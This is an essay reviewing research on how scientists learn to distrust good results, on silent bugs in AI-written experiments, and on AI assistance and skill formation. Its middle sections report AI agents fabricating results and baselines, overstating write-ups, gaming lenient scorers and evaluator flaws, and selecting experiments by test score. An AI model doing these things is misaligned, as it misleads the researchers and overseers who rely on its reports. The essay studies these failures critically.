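KC and colleagues ask what would happen in a field where success is rare, as it is in research. *When Success Is Rare and Competitive* (Lapré and Cravey, 2022) studied Formula One racing and found the opposite pattern, in which competitors learned from their own failures and from the successes of others. If the pattern depends on how often people succeed, the racing result is more relevant to machine learning than either study of surgeons.

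None of these fields closely resembles debugging, though. A patient's death is upsetting and sometimes beyond anyone's control, and Lee and Park note that lower stakes would probably provoke weaker emotions and less shifting of blame. A bug is nearly always somebody's mistake, and that person can fix it and rerun the experiment the same day. In all of these studies the failure is also visible when it happens, whereas a bug that inflates a score looks like a success until someone finds it.

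### A quiz with two possible answers

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach tested learning from failure in a series of experiments. In one, which Eskreis-Winkler describes in *Oops!*, more than 300 telemarketers took a customer service quiz with two possible answers to each question. Learning that one answer was wrong showed that the other was right, so failure provided the same information as success. *Not Learning From Failure* (2019) nevertheless reports that people learned less after failure, even when they could earn money by learning. They learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes. The paper's explanation is that failure threatens people's self-image, so they stop paying attention.

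Other researchers have repeated the finding. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, used one of the original tasks with 520 participants. Participants saw pairs of symbols from an invented script and guessed, for example, which one stood for an animal. One group received feedback that all their answers were right, and the other that all were wrong, regardless of what they chose. Participants then took a test with the questions reversed, in which they had to choose the symbol that stood for something *not* alive.

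In the two conditions that copied the original, the success group beat the failure group by 1.23 and 0.71 standard deviations, which are large differences. The gap shrank to 0.26 when participants started with the full payment and lost money for each wrong answer, instead of earning money for each right one, and to 0.31 when the program also showed the correct answer. Neither of the smaller gaps was statistically significant. The evidence that showing the answer narrows the gap is the weaker of the two, because the change from 0.71 to 0.31 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

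*Learning from failure* (2024) adds six experiments with 1,306 participants. Failure was again harmful in most of them, but the harm disappeared when a short explanation of the underlying rule followed the feedback. With that explanation, the failure group in some conditions then learned new material better than the success group.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out a problem in how the task is scored, which is that people who ignore the feedback may stick to their original guess. Suppose someone guesses that symbol A is the animal. In the reversed test, the consistent answer is that B is the thing that is not alive. That answer counts as correct if the program had said the guess was right, and incorrect if it had said the guess was wrong. A person who learned nothing would therefore get full marks in one group and zero in the other.

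A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in both groups a share *L* of the participants learn from the feedback, a share *K* ignore it and stay consistent, and the rest guess. The expected scores are

success group: ½ + *L*/2 + *K*/2

failure group: ½ + *L*/2 − *K*/2

If *L* and *K* are both 30%, the success group scores 80% and the failure group scores 50%. Because 50% is chance level, the failure group appears to have learned nothing, even though just as many of its members learned as in the success group.

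The model also allows another reading of the experiment with losses. If the threat of a loss only made people less likely to stick to their guesses, *K* would fall, so the failure group would do better, the success group would do worse, and the overall average would stay the same. Keith and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. The failure group rose above chance, the success group's lead over chance shrank, and the overall average did not change significantly.

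In *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures”*, the original researchers accept that consistency explains the results of some such tasks, but not of theirs. They argue that people would have to believe they should stand by their first intuition even after learning it was wrong. The critic's experiment counts against this reply because it produced the same gap without giving any feedback when people guessed. Replications with the same task can't settle the disagreement because they use the same scoring.

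In a later review, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach add a second obstacle to hurt pride: a failure contains less direct information than a success. It shows what did not work, and the person still has to figure out what would. This obstacle is mostly gone for a researcher who has tracked down a bug. They have seen the faulty line, corrected it and watched the score change, which is a lot like the quiz condition in which the program shows the correct answer. The quiz experiments are therefore weak evidence that people fail to learn from bugs they *find*. They may apply more to a researcher who gets a bad score, feels discouraged and drops the project without looking for the cause.

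### Learning from other people's bugs

Classroom evidence suggests that studying someone else's mistakes can be useful, so distrust may not have to come from finding one's own bugs. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2022), in *Productive versus vicarious failure*, had some students attempt a problem before the lesson, while others only saw another student's attempts. Both groups were equally well prepared for the lesson. In a related experiment, *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), students who watched the whole process of failing could use what they already knew to learn more from the lesson, while prior knowledge made no difference for students who had made the failed attempts themselves.

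Adults also learn a lot from each other at work. Park (2023), in *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare*, discusses a study of cosmetics sellers whom a department store assigned to shifts almost at random. Working beside able colleagues at the same counter raised their sales more than their own experience did. This is evidence about skill, not suspicion, but a beginner who works next to a careful colleague could pick up the colleague's checks in the same way.

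The statisticians at MD Anderson are an example from research itself. Baggerly says the Duke case prompted his department to introduce new rules for writing reports. Since 2007, his group has written its reports in Sweave, which combines the text with the code that produces the numbers, so that a reader can rerun the analysis. In published papers, he looks for the data, their origin, the code, the planned design and a description of any step done by hand, such as work in a spreadsheet, where a column can easily slip by one row.

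The errors behind these rules were made at Duke, but Baggerly and Coombes spent months reconstructing them. That work is much like debugging one's own code, except that they had no stake in the result. Having no stake may have helped, if people do look away from their own failures. The rules then applied to colleagues who had taken no part in the reconstruction. Those colleagues may be no more suspicious than before, but they still have to document their work.

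Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan came to the subject through a Princeton graduate seminar on the limits of prediction. Narayanan taught it with the sociologist Matthew Salganik in the fall of 2020, and Kapoor was one of the students. The seminar examined the idea that more data and better algorithms will make the future more and more predictable. Kapoor and Narayanan then found the leaks in the civil war papers by reading other people's code. So a class can at least start someone looking for errors in impressive results.

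This is not a pure case, however, because some of what the students learned from Narayanan may have come from his own bugs. He writes that he has had multiple failures of this kind in his applied work and expects that it will probably happen again. Such a mix is probably common, since somebody has to find a bug before anyone can teach others about it, but the students don't all have to repeat the mistake. His expectation of further failures also corrects the popular story, because it suggests that finding one's own bugs makes a researcher more suspicious but not immune to new ones.

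Published accounts of errors, such as Duvenaud's talk and Kapoor and Narayanan's list of 41 articles about leakage, can reach far more people than a mentor can. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers check their own work differently afterward. Tutorials can also teach mistakes, since Yang and colleagues' detector raised leakage warnings for some of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also propose a safeguard that depends less on attitude, a template called the "model info sheet" in which researchers have to argue explicitly that their experiment is free of each type of leakage. They say it would have exposed the leak in all four civil war papers. A researcher delighted with a result would have to answer the same questions as a suspicious one. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the sheet can't stop anyone from making false claims, and a researcher who wants the result to be true may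 fill it in carelessly.

These examples show that people can learn to check from things other than their own bugs, but not which source matters most in practice. Comparing experienced researchers with beginners wouldn't settle this. Experienced researchers have found more of their own bugs, but they have also had more mentors, received more reviews and read more retractions, and people who kept publishing errors may have left the field. Asking researchers where their distrust came from wouldn't settle it either, because they would mostly repeat the stories they like to tell.

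An experiment could give better evidence. The organizers could give trainees a project with a planted bug that raises the score, and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would get a hint and find the bug, another would read about the same bug in somebody else's project, and the third would get a checklist. Some weeks later, everyone would get a new project with a different bug and a high but plausible score, and the organizers would count how many look for an error before reporting the score. Ferman and Finamor's trap with the missing test scores shows that such a test is practical with a thousand people. The groups would have to be large, since fewer than one in ten candidates in that study noticed anything wrong.

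## Silent errors in experiments written by AI

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code by itself to carry out a request. When its program crashes, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again, and the researcher may never hear about the crash. A silent bug produces no error message to prompt a fix, so most of the bugs that reach the researcher should be silent.

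Suppose an AI agent's first draft of a large project has 70 bugs that crash the program and 30 silent ones. If the agent fixes all but one of the crashes and five of the silent bugs, 26 bugs reach the researcher, and 25 of them are silent. The proportion of silent bugs has risen, but an agent might well leave fewer of them than a person would. People also fix crashes before they show anyone their results.

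There is good evidence that agents deal with crashes by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 each for model usage. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. One agent fixed a problem that kept crashing four rented machines, a missing system directory. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

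Agents also do a growing share of research work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026, agents were completing 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Researchers have also measured how often agents miss silent errors, but mainly in ordinary software. Nobody appears to have counted the bugs in comparable research projects done with and without agents, so the claim that agents change the mix of bugs in research is a plausible inference.

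### Twenty requests in a row

The most detailed measurements come from BOBA-BENCH, a benchmark from Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026). It has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent gets one request at a time, changes the code and submits the result as finished. Hidden tests from the original project then check the submission. The agent never sees the test results, and the next request starts a new conversation with the code the agent left behind.

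Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra; GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash; and Kimi K3. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. A chain counted as complete if the code passed all the hidden tests at the end. Chain completion ranged from 39% for Opus 4.8 to 67% for Opus 5.5.

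Much of that drop is simple arithmetic. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time, independently at each step, has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 requests without a mistake. In the benchmark, 39% of chains had no mistake at any step, and agents repaired some of the others before the end. So the headline figure alone doesn't show that one mistake leads to another.

The comparison between broken and correct code is better evidence. Requests failed about twice as often when the code already contained an undetected mistake, partly because the requests after a mistake tended to be harder. But agents still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they attempted the same requests on the developers' own code. The table shows how often four of the models completed a request, depending on how many earlier requests were still failing.

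| Model | None failing | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Once an agent's earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents could build on it almost as well as on the developers' code, with a gap of less than four points for every model.

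The agents tested their work before submitting it, but passing their own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. This is presumably because an agent that misunderstands a request can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

Asking another model to review the code didn't help much either. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

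A single outside message helped agents repair more newly failing tests. Without one, they repaired between 8% and 30% of these tests while working on the next request. After a message saying only that verification had failed, they repaired between 28% and 60%.

BOBA-BENCH tests general software, and it can send that message because its tests define the right behavior. A research experiment usually has no such test for its final score. Agents may therefore do worse on research code, but the benchmark can't measure how much worse. Many experiments also don't involve 20 successive changes to the same program.

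### Systems that run the whole experiment

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that turn a research task into a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy datasets, data leakage, choosing a flattering measure of success, and using test results to decide which experiments to report. They invented a task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems' language models could not have seen it in training.

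They tested for leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score shows that something is wrong.

In four of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% after using only part of the supplied data or generating its own. It had not trained on the test data, and its papers did not always mention the change of data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, though only one exceeded the ceiling, by one point. A reader would have taken a score of 100% for a result on the original dataset, and this can happen even if the code has no bugs.

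The systems had to pick four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked measures because they made the results look better, but the order in which the task listed the measures affected the choice.

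Luo and colleagues tested how the systems decide which experiments to report. They took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the order of only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the swap, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%. Both systems were partly choosing by test score, which makes the reported score too high even if every calculation is correct.

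Luo and colleagues then tested how well an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor checked each project once from the paper alone and once with the code and the logs of the system's work.

| Fault | Correct judgments, paper alone | Correct judgments, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% |
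| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of a measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as guessing when it had only the paper. This agrees with the civil war papers, whose leaks were visible only in the code and data. But the auditor was not a human reviewer. The researchers also planted the leaks themselves and adjusted the logs to match, so real leaks may be harder to find.

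Even with the logs and code, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, the auditor would raise about 35 alarms per 100 projects, and only eight would be right. The language models in this study are also old, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

### Papers that disagree with their own files

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) audited 117 computer science papers written entirely by agents. Three agents each wrote 39 papers on 13 topics. The audit compared every paper with the code, logs and result files behind it, and counted a mismatch if the paper gave numbers that differed from the files or described parts of the method that were not in the code.

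| Agent and model | Papers with a mismatch | Papers with too few experiments | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 41% | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 26% | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 82% | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Some of Kimi Code's papers reported baselines that the agent had never run. Claude Code sometimes made up results when an experiment failed, which turned a visible failure into a silent error. Making up results is worse than fixing crashes but missing silent bugs, because the agent creates a new error.

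The scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, were lower when reviewers could see the code and logs. But the comparison was confounded, because one automatic reviewer scored the papers alone and three different ones scored them with the files. Zhang and colleagues also found that the first reviewer hardly distinguished good papers from bad. It gave human papers accepted at a leading conference an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34.

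This kind of audit misses most silent bugs. If a program has a data leak and the paper copies its output correctly, the paper will still match the files. Codex's 5% therefore shows that it usually reported its programs' output accurately, but the programs themselves may still have been wrong.

Overstated conclusions can mislead a researcher much as silent bugs do. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

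Kirgis and colleagues studied agents that were more honest. They read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a finding look better. The agents tended to start with appealing claims and then drop them in favor of negative findings. The researchers who wrote the two original papers still rejected both of the agents' papers, mainly because the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions were unsupported. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

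These agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small tests on artificial data. A bug that hid a real effect in one of those tests could have gone unnoticed, though Kirgis and colleagues don't report one.

### When an agent searches for a high score

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes fast programs for graphics processors. Sakana claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual PyTorch versions. Programmers outside the company tried the code and could not reproduce some of the speedups, and one measured a slowdown. The evaluator was supposed to check that each program gave the right answer, but a flaw in how it handled memory let some programs avoid the check. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, apologized and promised to correct its evaluation and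 its claims.

A search for high scores is especially likely to find such flaws. Suppose one program in a thousand triggers a flaw that gives it an enormous score. A person who writes a single program will almost certainly not trigger it, but a system that tries a thousand programs has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, and will then keep that program because it scored best.

Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that his system's Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents exploited lenient scoring four times in October 2026 while searching for better solutions to open problems. One task was to build the smallest possible model that adds two ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of the model's five adjustable numbers into the program as constants, which the scoring code didn't count, so the model was scored as having only one.

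A more ordinary mistake got through every check. In a fully automatic run, the agents looked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 31 numbers in order. The record is 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent that set up the task reversed the two ends of the scoring scale:

| Comparisons | Score the network should get | Score it would get |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1 |
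| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 | 0.636 | 0.364 |

A program confirmed that the scoring code counted comparisons correctly in known cases. One agent tried to get 23 invalid solutions accepted and failed. Another agent, which had never seen the scoring code, checked the final result with its own program. None of these checks tested whether a better network got a higher score. The agent that wrote the report noticed that the record's score was 0.545 in one file and 0.4545 in another, but didn't find out why they differed.

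The mistake did no damage because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the search would have scored it as worse and the report would have left it out. Ganesan had himself made the same mistake of reversing a scale when he set up a chip design task, but he caught it before any agent started work. He proposes checking that solutions known to be better score higher.

Even with correct scoring, an apparent improvement found in a long search can be due to luck. Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, has an agent repeatedly edit the training program of a small language model and test each change. According to *Part III* (2026), an online chapter about autonomous discovery, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%.

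If none of 700 changes had any effect, the best would still look about three standard deviations better than average by chance. The 11% saving may well be real, since training time is easy to measure again.

### Errors that AI found

Ganesan's agents also found faults in code and data he had given them. One noticed that two files in a standard benchmark were identical, though they were supposed to describe different circuits. Another found that one of his formulas failed at a point in the best known solution. Two reported that a checking program crashed because he had left placeholders in it. The agents that gamed the count of adjustable numbers pointed out the loophole when asked about risks for a reviewer.

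In another automatic run, an AI auditor caught an outdated record. The agents were looking for a large set of binary words that remain distinguishable after any two digits are lost. The agent that chose the problem took the record to be 215 words, the figure in a 2026 paper, but the auditor found a set of 223 on a public leaderboard. Without this correction, the system could have rediscovered a published solution and reported it as a new record.

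An AI reviewer also caught two errors in a report about a possible planet, including a date that was off by 1,000 days. But Ganesan found other errors himself, such as a script that counted a chip's design violations after the first round of wiring instead of the last. His examples show that agents can find silent errors, but not how often they do.

Kirgis and colleagues describe behavior closer to the habit of distrusting good results. In one project, a test on a second model seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding. The reversal would have made a more appealing paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The researchers also found five cases in which a helper agent misreported results. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five before they reached the final papers.

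AI has also found errors that experts had missed for years, such as the silent bugs in PyTorch that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues discovered with a language model.

The evidence on published research is less clear. The concerns that an AI agent raised about computational physics papers have not yet been confirmed as errors, and detectors such as scicode-lint raise many false alarms. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which language models struggled to find errors in scientific manuscripts.

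Newer models may be better at noticing errors in what they are given. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an experiment in which an agent has to work out how a material conducts heat. The agent gets a simulator that may leave out part of the real physics, and nobody warns it. When the simulator did leave something out, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting.

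These successes are compatible with the poor reviews in BOBA-BENCH. The auditor could compare the record with a public leaderboard, the lead agent could check its helpers' reports against their work, and the agent in the heat experiment could run further measurements. The reviewers in BOBA-BENCH had to judge whether code fulfilled a request without an independent source for the right answer.

Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, describe their rules for AI-written code. They develop software at Idaho National Laboratory that simulates how tritium, a fuel for fusion reactors, moves through materials. They warn that AI-written code can look plausible and still contain a wrong formula or unit conversion, and that similar models may make the same mistake in the code and in its tests. They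 therefore require every change to pass tests based on known solutions or laboratory measurements, and an independent human reviewer has to approve it. An AI reviewer can comment first, but its approval doesn't count.

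## What researchers learn when AI writes and debugs the code

Rules like the Idaho laboratory's rely on a human reviewer who can tell when something is wrong. The worry is that researchers will lose this ability, or never acquire it, once AI does most of the debugging. The argument has four steps:

1. AI fixes most of the errors that come up during programming.
2. The researcher therefore meets fewer errors.
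3. The researcher learns less about how code fails.
4. Knowing less about how code fails, the researcher is less suspicious of a good result.

Few people dispute the first step, since agents already get past most crashes without help. A randomized trial from January 2026 is directly relevant to the next two steps. The evidence on the last step is mostly indirect.

### A trial with 52 programmers

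In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also got a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request.

The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that looks up records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts.

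| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time for the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Median number of errors met | 1 | 3 |

The averages come from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The difference in quiz scores is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01), but the difference in time could easily be (*p* = 0.39). The paper also gives the quiz gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15% rather than 17%, a minor discrepancy.

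The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin did not preregister this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

The researchers think the people without AI learned more because they met more errors and had to resolve them. Some of these errors were specific to Trio. For example, calls to certain functions need "await" in front of them. If the programmer leaves it out, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. Anyone who works out what the warning means has learned a concept that was on the quiz.

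This is plausible, but the trial randomized access to the assistant, not how many errors people met. People with AI also spent much less time writing code, which could explain the gap just as well. The trial therefore supports the second step of the argument and shows that people can learn less with AI, but it doesn't show that they learn less *because* they meet fewer errors.

### Six ways of using the assistant

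Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| What the participants did | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
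| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people in the first three rows averaged 33%. Those in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the people without AI, so using an assistant doesn't have to prevent learning. The people who left the debugging to the AI scored lowest, which fits the worry, but there were only four of them. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

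But the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who already understood this kind of programming may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The comparison with the group without AI is also unfair, because the last three rows contain the more successful half of the AI users, while the 67% is an average over everyone who worked without AI.

### Criticism of the trial

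The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the study's two groups, one with an AI assistant and one without, worked under conditions too different to compare. The programming site apparently had no code completion (suggestions for the rest of a line as one types), but the AI users could get this kind of help from the assistant. In the post's view, the trial therefore compared people who had tools with people who had none, and put the second group under more stress. In a pilot study, people without AI had indeed struggled with ordinary Python syntax until the researchers added hints.

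Poor tools and stress should have lowered the scores of the people without AI, so they don't easily explain why these people did better. But without code completion, people may have had to work through details that a modern editor would have handled, and learned from that. The trial would then overstate what a programmer with good tools loses by using AI. The quiz gap was larger in the pilot, before the hints were added (1.7 standard deviations instead of 0.74), which fits this idea, but 20 people are too few to tell.

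The post also gives a reason to doubt that errors explain the gap: the people who had the AI debug their code met the most errors but scored lowest. The paper's main text doesn't give error counts for each group, but even if the post is right, these people left the errors to the AI. The seven who asked only about concepts met many errors, fixed them alone and scored 65%. The gap may therefore depend on who resolves the errors rather than who encounters them.

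Another critic, in sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, complains that the paper doesn't name the programming site or give the assistant's instructions, which makes the trial hard to repeat. The same critic infers from the results of four people, two in each group, that less experienced programmers became much faster with AI and learned just as much.

Both critics make a better point about the quiz's timing. Participants took it right after the tasks, so it measured what they understood then, not what they would remember a week later.

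The study also has limits as evidence about silent bugs. Trio has nothing to do with machine learning, and most of the errors produced a message or a warning. Participants given a debugging question know there is something to find, whereas a researcher with a good score has to suspect a bug before looking for one. The assistant was a chat window rather than an agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because the user has even less to do.

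### When an agent writes the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write or adapt most of it themselves. Every student then answered questions about their own program.

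The students with the agent built better pages in less time, but their understanding of those pages was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They lost most of their advantage when they had to add features without the agent. They knew they understood less but still preferred the agent.

Some students saw no need to look at the agent's changes because they could see the page working in the preview. One rarely looked, despite thinking that this would be harmful in the long run. People stop checking when they see a working preview, just as they do when an experiment gets a good score. The seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending the next request. But the first group already knew more about web programming beforehand.

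This is the closest evidence for the last step of the argument, but it comes from a few comments rather than from measuring how much the students checked. The students were also building a game for course credit, so they had less reason to check than a researcher about to publish.

### Learning in other subjects

Another trial gives some evidence of how long the loss lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) analyzed results from 55 students who solved three C programming tasks with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users got better marks for their code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about the tasks (41% against 53%). Two days later the memory scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap had not closed. The test did not measure the ability to find a bug.

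People may also become less willing to struggle with a problem. That would matter a great deal for silent bugs, because searching for one can take days and may find nothing. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked on fraction problems with or without an AI that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

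The people who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The gap in skipping was larger and statistically significant in the other two experiments, but one of them had a flaw that may have left more weak participants in the AI group. The evidence that AI lowers unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up. This all happened within about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again later.

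In the same experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This gap may reflect who chose to ask for hints rather than any benefit from the hints themselves. Participants who had the AI available and said they never used it solved 89%, far more than the people who had no AI at all. Leaving the AI unused is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same kind of selection could explain the differences between the six groups in Shen and Tamkin's trial. It is also a problem for *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had chosen to ask for AI help with logic puzzles were slower afterward without it.

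*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial with the opposite result. In it, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking things up. The gains faded for the few who had the AI write the essay.

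The results may differ from those of the programming trials because the tests measured different things. A student can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but debugging is a skill learned through practice, and someone who hands it to an AI doesn't get that practice.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews these and other studies and finds that AI sometimes helps people build skills and sometimes hinders them. The results seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but no study in the review randomized that. The closest is a trial by Bastani and colleagues, which randomized the kind of AI that about a thousand high school students used to practice mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised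 practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

Longer studies are rarer. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* reports on a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. With AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%.

### Experts who stop practicing

Experienced researchers have already learned how code fails, so the danger for them is forgetting. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* explains two terms medical researchers use. Deskilling is when an expert gets worse from lack of practice, and never-skilling is when a beginner never gets good.

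The best field evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A missed growth is like a silent bug in that the doctor gets no sign of the mistake.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop.

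A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find this. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
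| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. The less experienced ones found more growths with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were not measurably better or worse afterward than before.

The AI never helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The adjusted estimates from the two countries also overlap within their margins of error, so it remains unclear whether experts lose this skill. Colonoscopy is also a visual task that the doctors kept performing every week, whereas a researcher who leaves all the code to an agent stops practicing altogether.

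### From learning less to checking less

Even if researchers learn less about how code fails, they won't necessarily believe good results more readily. Most of the errors that AI handles for them are crashes, and fixing a crash doesn't teach anyone to distrust a high score. Researchers learn that by finding bugs that raised a score, and they rarely found such bugs even when they wrote all their own code.

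Crashes make researchers look at their code and data. Someone who prints a table to find out why a program stopped may notice that half the rows are duplicates. If an agent fixes the crash in seconds, the researcher loses that reason to look.

Trust in the AI could also reduce checking directly. Shen and Tamkin cite two surveys of knowledge workers. One links frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, and in the other, people reported putting in less mental effort when they used AI. Surveys like these can't establish causation. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, describes the opposite danger, that scientists will trust AI too little and hold back sound results, which Barnes considers arguably worse.

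There are also three reasons to think that the habit of distrust could survive.

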